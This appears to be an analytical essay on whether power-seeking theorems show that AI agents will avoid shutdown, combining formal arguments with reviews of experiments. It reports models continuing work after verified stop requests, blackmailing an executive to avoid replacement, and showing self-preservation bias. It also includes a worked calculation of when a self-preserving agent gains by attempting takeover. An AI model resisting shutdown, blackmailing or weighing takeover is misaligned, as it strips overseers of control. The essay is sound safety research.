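A revisiting policy for a state is one that is certain to bring the agent back to that state. Krakovna and Kramar call a state recurrent if it has such a policy. If the agent can also be sure of reaching the state from where it is now, one policy can do both. The expected discounted visit count V adds γᵗ⁻¹ for every step t that the agent spends in the state. If the agent first arrives at step k and returns every c steps, then

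V = γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γᶜ).

For k = 20 and c = 5, V is 0.33 at γ = 0.9, about 17 at γ = 0.99 and about 197 at γ = 0.999. An agent that keeps returning makes infinitely many visits, so V grows without bound as γ approaches 1. It exceeds 1 for every γ above a threshold, about 0.936 in this example.

Now let T be the reward of the terminal state and X the reward of a recurrent state with V above 1. In this model, the agent collects T only once. The proof compares the two options before and after a swap, leaving out a factor of γ that they share:

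- Before the swap, shutdown is worth T. Revisiting the recurrent state is worth at least XV, because the other rewards along the way can't be negative.
- If shutdown is optimal, T is at least XV. Since V is above 1, T is greater than X, unless both are zero and the options tie.
- After the swap, shutdown is worth X, and revisiting is worth at least TV. This is more than T, which is more than X, so the agent stays active.

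If n recurrent states have V above 1, there are n such swaps, each moving the high reward T to a different state. The retargetability theorem then implies that at least n/(n+1) of the untied training-compatible goals in each orbit favour staying active.

The swapped goal must still fit the training, and the proof needs a condition for this that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. It is sound if the agent couldn't have reached the new states from any state it visited in training. CoinRun meets this condition because each level is a separate game. To see how the proof can fail otherwise, suppose that during training the agent always turned left into a room with a reward of 5 per step, and never opened a door on the right. Behind the door, it could shut down for a single reward of 10 or stay in a room with no reward. At γ = 0.999, turning left is worth about 5,000 and is clearly best. The swap gives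 the room behind the door a reward of 10 per step, or about 10,000 in total, so turning left is no longer optimal and the new goal doesn't fit the training.

### When the agent sees each state only once

If no state repeats, n is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Its conclusion may still hold, depending on how the model rewards shutdown. The agent collects the terminal reward once in Krakovna and Kramar's model, but at every step in Turner and colleagues' model, where the terminal state is a 1-cycle. Collecting it at every step multiplies its total discounted value by 1/(1−γ). The table shows whether the swap always turns an agent away from shutdown at γ = 0.999.

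| When the agent can visit the other state | V | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1,000 | Always works | Always works |
| At every fifth step | 200 | Always works | Can fail |
| Once, at the next step | 1 | Always works | Can fail |
| Once, ten steps later | 0.99 | Fails only if the two rewards are within about 1% | Can fail |

For example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can visit another state once for a reward of 0.5, and all other rewards are zero. Shutdown is worth 1,000 and the visit 0.5. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 500 and the visit 1. The agent still shuts down, because it can collect the other state's reward only once.

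In an environment that never repeats, new states can still make shutdown less likely to be optimal, but only up to a point. Suppose every active state leads to a choice of two new ones, without end, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a very patient agent, the best path then averages about 0.815 per step. Shutdown gives one randomly drawn reward at every step, and that reward exceeds 0.815 about 18 per cent of the time. Although the agent has infinitely many states ahead of it, it can collect each high reward only once. If it could instead stay forever in any one of 999 states, shutdown would be best only 0.1 per cent of the time.

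If shutdown gives a reward only once, an agent tends to avoid it even when no state recurs and the agent has no later choices. Suppose the agent can shut down or walk through n new states in a fixed order before the episode ends. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, shutdown is best with probability 1/(n+1)!, which is 1/6 for n = 2 and 1/720 for n = 5. The agent keeps going because every step adds to its total reward. If rewards are instead uniform between −1 and 0, every step lowers the total, and shutdown is best with probability 719/720 for n = 5. Avoiding shutdown here therefore depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative, rather than on recurrence.

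### Rewards on features that recur

A goal can also reward features, such as whether a program passes its tests, and these can recur even if the full state never does. If V counts the steps at which a feature is present, the swap works for features as it did for states. The features need not form an MDP, because the proof uses only how often each one appears. If shutdown gives reward at every step, however, the swap also requires that the agent be able to keep the feature present all the time.

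But this repair creates a problem, because the features that recur during an agent's work have usually appeared in its training too. A coding agent may have seen thousands of passing tests in training, and only goals that explain its efforts to pass them are consistent with that training. Swapping the reward for passing tests with the reward for being off can produce a goal that is inconsistent with it. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

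Their theorem therefore needs states that are new to the agent but also recur. States that include a complete log never recur, and familiar features of the world recur but aren't new. Some features may meet both requirements, such as a status display that the agent never saw in training and that keeps returning to the same few readings. Only features like these can supply the n alternatives.

For familiar features, training leaves few reward functions to count. Suppose training fixes the reward for passing tests at 1 per step, the agent can keep the tests passing, and being off also earns a reward at every step. Shutdown is best half the time if the reward for being off is uniform between 0 and 2, but never if it is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Which range is realistic depends on what training teaches the agent about being off.

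Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines an agent that finds an unattended albino snake for the first time. If it has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, it will probably leave this snake alone too. The assumption implies that the agent would leave it alone with probability at most one half, and that this probability falls with each additional thing the agent could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that current systems represent general features such as theft and apply what they have learned about them to new cases.

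This is a strong objection to equal probabilities, but it doesn't show what trained agents have learned about shutdown. Thorstad himself accepts that training may include too little experience with shutdown requests.

### A coding agent that works for a week

Suppose a company gives an agent a week and 10,000 tool calls (commands to other software) to move its records to a new database. The agent edits files, runs tests and adds every command to a log that it can't erase. A language model chooses each command based on the text in its context window, which can hold only a limited amount.

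| Part of the agent's world | Returns to an earlier value? | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Often | Stay until someone changes the code |
| File contents | Yes, if the agent undoes its edits | Remain |
| Log | Never | Remains |
| Context window | Practically never | Disappears unless something saves it |
| Remaining tool calls | Never | Can go to another session |
| Emails and payments already sent | No | Remain |

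The context window is finite, but it has too many possible contents for repetition to be likely. If it holds 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 10^1,000,000 possible contents when full. There is no reason to expect an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls to have the same contents in its window twice.

The shrinking budget alone prevents recurrence, just as a clock would, so n is zero. If the goal is about the finished database, we can still compare final outcomes, as in any environment with a deadline.

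For such a goal, the end of a session may not be terminal. It stops this run of the model from acting and may erase its working context, but the files and log survive, and the operator can start another session that picks up the work. Suppose the current session would finish the job with probability 0.9, and a later session would finish it with probability q if this one stopped now. If the agent's only goal is that the job gets finished, stopping lowers its probability of success by 0.9 − q. That is 0.05 if q = 0.85, and 0.9 if the operator cancels the project, so that q = 0. If a better model takes over and q = 0.95, stopping raises the probability by 0.05.

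Good handover notes raise q, which weakens this agent's reason to resist shutdown. They make no difference to an agent that values only what it finishes in its own session, because q is always zero for that goal. A shutdown can therefore be a minor delay under one goal and a complete loss under the other, even though both goals fit a training history in which every session ran to completion.

### How language models respond to a stop request

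Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message also told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

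*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials and that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team and blame unclear instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted any response other than immediately accepting shutdown as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers first.

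| What the model was told | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow shutdown if it happens | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each, though a true resistance rate of up to about 0.6 per cent could still produce that result. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they don't rule out a weak one.

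In the discussion below their post, one commenter replied that instrumental convergence never required a survival drive, and that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning exactly as the thesis predicts. A defender of the team's view called this "narrow" instrumental convergence and considered it much less worrying, because a clear instruction can override it. The commenter is right about the theorems, which require only a goal that shutdown would interfere with. This experiment can't show whether clear instructions will keep working as agents take on longer tasks.

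Conflicting instructions don't explain every case. *The Law of Stop* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models faced replacement in a simulated company and blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. Another commenter on the DeepMind post quoted Anthropic's finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

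A newer study comes closer to the week-long coding agent. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut recorded work sessions at ten different points, inserted one of six stop requests and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 sessions from each of three sources: bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' conversations with coding agents (SWE-chat). With seven models, this gave 63,000 tests. In the main version, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't comply.

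| Model | Bug fixes, with check | Bug fixes, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Developer sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
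| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Some of this resistance looks like caution about who sent the request. On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, although few of those models used the signature check. Caution can be correct, since a stop request may be unauthorised. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

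But models didn't always comply after confirming the sender. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request. Some models gave priority to the task or to submitting nearly complete work. The non-compliance rate for these sessions may be somewhat too high, because in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In the two benchmarks, the researchers never executed the models' commands, so "continuing" meant only proposing another step.

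Thorstad objected that Palisade had studied a single task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The newer study weakens both objections, because it covers 150 sessions and every model showed some non-compliance. His other objection, that the models weren't doing anything seriously harmful, also applies to these sessions.

Earlier models were less responsive to requests mid-task. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during a routine server check, and neither stopped in any of 40 runs. When the request appeared in the server's output, they never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs. Control software outside the model ended all 120 runs in which Munirathinam tested it, so an operator who controls that software doesn't need the model to cooperate.

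In another kind of test, models choose between software systems. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the same comparison twice, once as the current system and once as its replacement. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it had that role, but replacing it when it had the role of the replacement. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. The measure can't distinguish self-preservation from arguing for whichever side the model is assigned, because both would produce the same pattern.

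Developers also reported incidents with long-running agents in 2026. In one, according to the Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026), an internal OpenAI model prepared for its own shutdown. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and judged that none of the studies reliably predicts behaviour in real use.

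### Shares of goals and rates of runs

If a proof about how many reward functions favour an action is correct, experiments can test only whether its assumptions describe a particular system. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the retargetability results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent", and calls Krakovna and Kramar's result analytic rather than experimental.

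A resistance rate of 90 per cent is a share of runs with one model and a few instructions, whereas 90 per cent of an orbit is a share of rearranged goals. To estimate the share of an orbit, researchers would have to move rewards between outcomes, including giving some agents goals that are best achieved by being off. In all 150 sessions of *ShutdownMod*, the original task gave the model a reason to continue. A model with such a task may resist shutdown even if there is only one way to complete the task, so its resistance doesn't confirm that having more options was the cause.

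Compliance with stop requests doesn't refute the theorems either. If a model has learned to value obeying these requests, stopping best serves its goal, and the theorems allow such exceptions because they are about most goals, not all.

The models also don't behave like optimal agents with one fixed goal. In the DeepMind experiment, changing the instructions raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent, even though shutdown had the same consequences for its maths problems. Either the new wording changed the model's goal or the model wasn't optimizing a fixed one. Progress through a task had no consistent effect on compliance. DeepSeek's non-compliance on bug fixes rose from 1.6 per cent at the earliest interruptions to 6.1 per cent at the latest, while Qwen's on command-line tasks fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent.

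The assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely is easier to test. The seven models in *ShutdownMod* together complied with more than 96 per cent of stop requests in each of the three settings when they could check the sender. This fits Thorstad's view that models apply what they learned in training to new cases. But it is only weak evidence against the assumption, because stop requests may not have been new to these models. The seven models also have at most seven learned goals between them, however many times researchers test them. Researchers could test the assumption directly by training many copies of an agent on the same rewards, putting each copy in the same unfamiliar situation and counting how many shut down.

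## From the theorems to claims about the physical world

Nobody can work out what a real machine will do just by counting possible goals. To get from the shutdown theorem to a danger for humanity, an argument needs at least six premises:

1. The theorem is correct.
2. The agent's real environment has the structure that the theorem requires.
3. The agent is close to optimal and farsighted.
4. Its goal is typical of "most" goals.
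5. Avoiding shutdown leads it to gather resources.
6. Gathering resources disempowers people.

Someone who accepts the theorem and gives each of the other premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that they all hold at about 33 per cent. If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five objections to arguments of this kind. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) reuses much of that text, reduces the objections to three and adds a reply to informal arguments about misaligned AI. The table compares his position with the 2021 paper and Turner's 2023 notes.

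| Premise | Turner and colleagues, 2021 | Turner, 2023 | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem correct | Prove it | Accepts | Does not dispute |
| Environment has the structure | Expect it in many environments | Does not discuss | Replies that designers could change the structure |
| Agent near-optimal and farsighted | Concede that trained agents rarely are optimal, but expect the conclusions to generalize | Rejects optimality | Doubts that the model fits advanced agents |
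| Goal typical | Assume it only when nothing else is known | Rejects treating rewards as goals | Rejects |
| Leads to gathering resources | Conjecture it | Does not discuss | Finds no adequate argument |
| Disempowers people | Have no formal account yet | Does not discuss | Finds no adequate argument |

### What Turner and colleagues claimed

Turner and colleagues imagine designers trying to deactivate a misbehaving agent that maximizes average reward. They write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They then conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

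In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and his coauthors expected their key conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs. But they warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they made no claim about when AI systems might do so on a large scale. On AXRP in 2021, Turner said the paper by itself shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", partly because it assumes optimal policies and full observability.

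Their position on goals was also conditional. They wrote that, with no other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the theorem's conditions hold. They accepted that we do have other information, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They thought bad incentives might still be hard to avoid, but didn't estimate how hard.

Turner made a stronger claim about environments in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He argued that if a single state represents deactivation, no reasonable model could have most agents agreeing to be deactivated. But in some models, every course of action ends in the same state. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a version of Pac-Man with the same "game over" screen for every death, Turner agreed that average-optimal agents would have no particular tendency to stay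 alive.

### Does a more complex world strengthen the incentive?

Turner and colleagues thought that more complex environments probably have stronger power-seeking incentives, because there are often many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be. They asked whether having a million suitable relabellings, rather than one, would guarantee a stronger incentive.

More relabellings strengthen the guarantee only if they move the high reward to different endings. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through 14 corridor states to the only other place where it can stay. Swapping shutdown with that place is a suitable relabelling, and combining this swap with pairwise swaps among the corridor states gives about 2.4 million suitable relabellings. With IID continuous rewards, shutdown is still average-optimal half the time, because the corridor's rewards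 don't affect the average.

A more complex world can also weaken the incentive. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of nine places. Then add to the world one yes-or-no detail that matters to its goal. The table gives the chance that shutdown is best if each distinct ending has a reward drawn independently from the same uniform distribution.

| What determines the extra detail | Chance that shutdown is best |
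|---|---|
| There is no extra detail | 10% |
| The agent, but only while it is active | 5% |
| The agent, even after shutdown | 10% |
| A coin toss, whatever the agent does | 10% |
| A coin toss, but only while the agent is active | 20% |

Complexity therefore strengthens the incentive when it consists of things that an agent can control only while it is active. Factories and bank accounts may fit, but the weather mostly doesn't. The authors' intuition is plausible for a very capable agent, but it doesn't follow from complexity alone.

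The agent also has to know how to use its options. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. If it goes left, half of its next actions lead to one ending and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With IID continuous rewards, an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third and fourth endings, so it goes left with probability 2/3.

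The paper uses a version of POWER based on the policies such an agent knows to measure what it can achieve. With uniform rewards, this value is 1/2 before the agent has learned anything, 3/4 when it knows three endings and 5/6 when it knows all five. Greater skill therefore makes the premise about near-optimal agents more realistic but doesn't make the agent's goal any more typical.

### Turner's reassessment

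In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, similar to the one on his post about observation histories. He called *Seeking Power* "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because, he said, it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had absorbed another of his posts, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

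In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, and the agent follows a policy that maximizes it. In training, reward is a signal the algorithm uses to adjust the agent, which then acts on whatever it has learned, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin. We therefore can't determine what goal such an agent will pursue by rearranging its reward function in a proof.

Part of the argument still holds despite this objection. The proof works for any function of states that an agent maximizes, so we can apply it to learned goals instead of rewards. But the premise about typical goals then becomes a claim about which goals training produces, and an orbit of reward functions is no evidence for that claim. Krakovna and Kramar tried to address this problem by counting only goals consistent with the agent's training. We also have to assume that the trained system maximizes some function.

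Thorstad similarly distinguishes what training rewards from what a system optimizes internally. He argues that agents in the models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. A capable agent would probably understand those reasons, but that doesn't settle whether they would motivate it. Thorstad asks for an argument that they would not.

### Thorstad's missing link

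The argument for catastrophe depends on a claim Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many intelligent agents would probably pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that most people find money useful but few would rob a bank for it, and even fewer want to rule the world.

Thorstad is right that Turner and colleagues argue for a different premise, that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity would resist shutdown. That premise answers people who say we could simply switch a dangerous system off, but it gives no reason to think the system is dangerous. The theorem could still matter a great deal to someone who already has another reason to expect dangerous goals, since an off switch would otherwise be a good defence.

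He traces the result to modelling shutdown as a 1-cycle, which agents avoid because it closes off their options. That explanation is incomplete, because the alternatives may close off options too. In Turner's Tic-Tac-Toe example, five of a player's six moves end the game at once, and the sixth leads to five other possible endings. With IID rewards and a patient player, the sixth move is best half the time and each of the others is best a tenth of the time. The player gets stuck in a final position whatever it does, and it tends to avoid any particular ending because there are nine others.

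Thorstad's Dreamland problem replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with a network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the agent can stay in any Dreamland state and rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that entering Dreamland is average-optimal is 76 per cent with ten states and 97 per cent with 100, compared with 23.5 per cent for the single shutdown state.

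He then poses a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by building it. If agents would instead value all its states similarly, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

A defender can reply that, as with the action log, only differences that affect the agent's reward should count. If every kind of sheep-counting has the same reward, Dreamland is one outcome and its probability falls back to 23.5 per cent. An agent that wants to run a factory would have no reason to enter, so Dreamland would be a poor safety measure against it. But the defender needs evidence about which differences affect reward under real goals, and the theorem provides none.

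The 2026 paper's last objection concerns whether we can learn about actual agents by rearranging their goals. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street (which he values at 1), rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Only six of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions make helping her best. Adding more crimes to the list would lower that share without making him more likely to commit one.

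Given this objection, a claim about "most goals" does not directly imply a claim about "most agents". But an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a rearranged goal. An agent that values only helping old ladies has a reason to stay on after helping one, so that it can help the next. It would accept shutdown only if it also gave enough weight to something else, such as obeying its operators.

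Thorstad expects advanced systems to have values of that kind. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that a model can give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do during a long task. In the shutdown experiments, some models kept working after verifying a request to stop.

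### Resources and other people

Even if an agent avoids shutdown, the theorem doesn't imply that it will gather resources. In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth attributed this gap to the model, and Turner agreed. An unstructured MDP treats the whole world as a single state, which makes it hard to describe resources or agents competing for them.

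Wentworth suggested starting from how one part of the world affects another. In a real-time strategy game, players create and lose units and buildings, but over a long game mostly a few resource counts matter, so players who want to control anything in the long run will compete for those resources. This supports the resource conjecture better than counting cycles does, but it covers only goals about distant parts of the world. For example, a robot that only has to put a parcel in a nearby bay may need little more than a charged battery.

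Thorstad notes that the argument would imply catastrophe if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. But trying to take over can be riskier than cooperating. Suppose an agent cares only about staying on, and its operators will shut it down with probability 5 per cent if it cooperates. If a takeover attempt would fail with probability 20 per cent, and failure means shutdown, the agent should cooperate. If the operators have already decided to switch it off, it should try to take over.

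Whether an agent gains power at people's expense depends on the situation. On the podcast AXRP, Turner expected that an AI would gain power largely by taking it from people, because people already compete for power and have probably used up the easy ways to get it. Filan pointed out that someone who invents a computer and sells copies also gives the buyers new abilities.

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos had a preliminary result for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A player's power is the best payoff they could get against the others' current strategies. The players' combined power is at least the fixed total, and equals it only when each is already playing the best reply to the others. Two poor chess players can therefore both have the power to win. As they improve, their combined power falls to the fixed total, and after that neither can gain power except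 at the other's expense. Turner said he didn't yet understand games without a fixed total, which include Filan's example.

The formal measure, POWER, also doesn't measure power over people. Thorstad says that an agent could count as seeking power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. This is true if POWER is calculated from that agent's goal alone. But with uniform random rewards, shutdown has less POWER than R1, so the same agent gives up POWER by shutting down. Neither calculation depends on what happens to anyone else.

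### What a proof about structure can do

The agents in Turner and colleagues' model have no survival instinct, yet most of them avoid shutdown. The structure of an environment can therefore create a tendency to seek power. This is a good answer to the AI researchers, among them Yann LeCun, who had dismissed worries about power-seeking as projecting human instincts onto machines. Whether the environment creates this tendency in a particular AI system depends on the system's goal and abilities, which the theorems take as given.

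Turner drew a practical lesson from this in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. If you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings usually blows up your computer and kills you, he wrote, you wouldn't start typing your thesis until you understood what caused the explosions. The analogy supports caution when nobody knows how a designed goal differs from a random one. It weakens as people gain experience with designed goals, but only if that experience includes systems capable enough to resist.

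Sceptics can also appeal to counting. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios. His claim and the theorem can both be true. If there are 1,000 endings with IID continuous rewards and one of them is shutdown, each ending is best 0.1 per cent of the time, so the 999 that avoid shutdown are together best 99.9 per cent of the time. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how many of those 999 endings harm people and how likely real agents are to prefer the harmful ones.

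On AXRP, Turner raised the best case against his own view. He suggested that training on many cooperative tasks might produce general-purpose agents with a strong drive to cooperate and narrow goals that don't extend to the whole universe. These agents might also respond to their surroundings in a sophisticated but reflex-like way, as a thermostat does, instead of comparing possible futures. He didn't think this argument was correct, but a theorem about agents that choose the best outcome can't rule it out.
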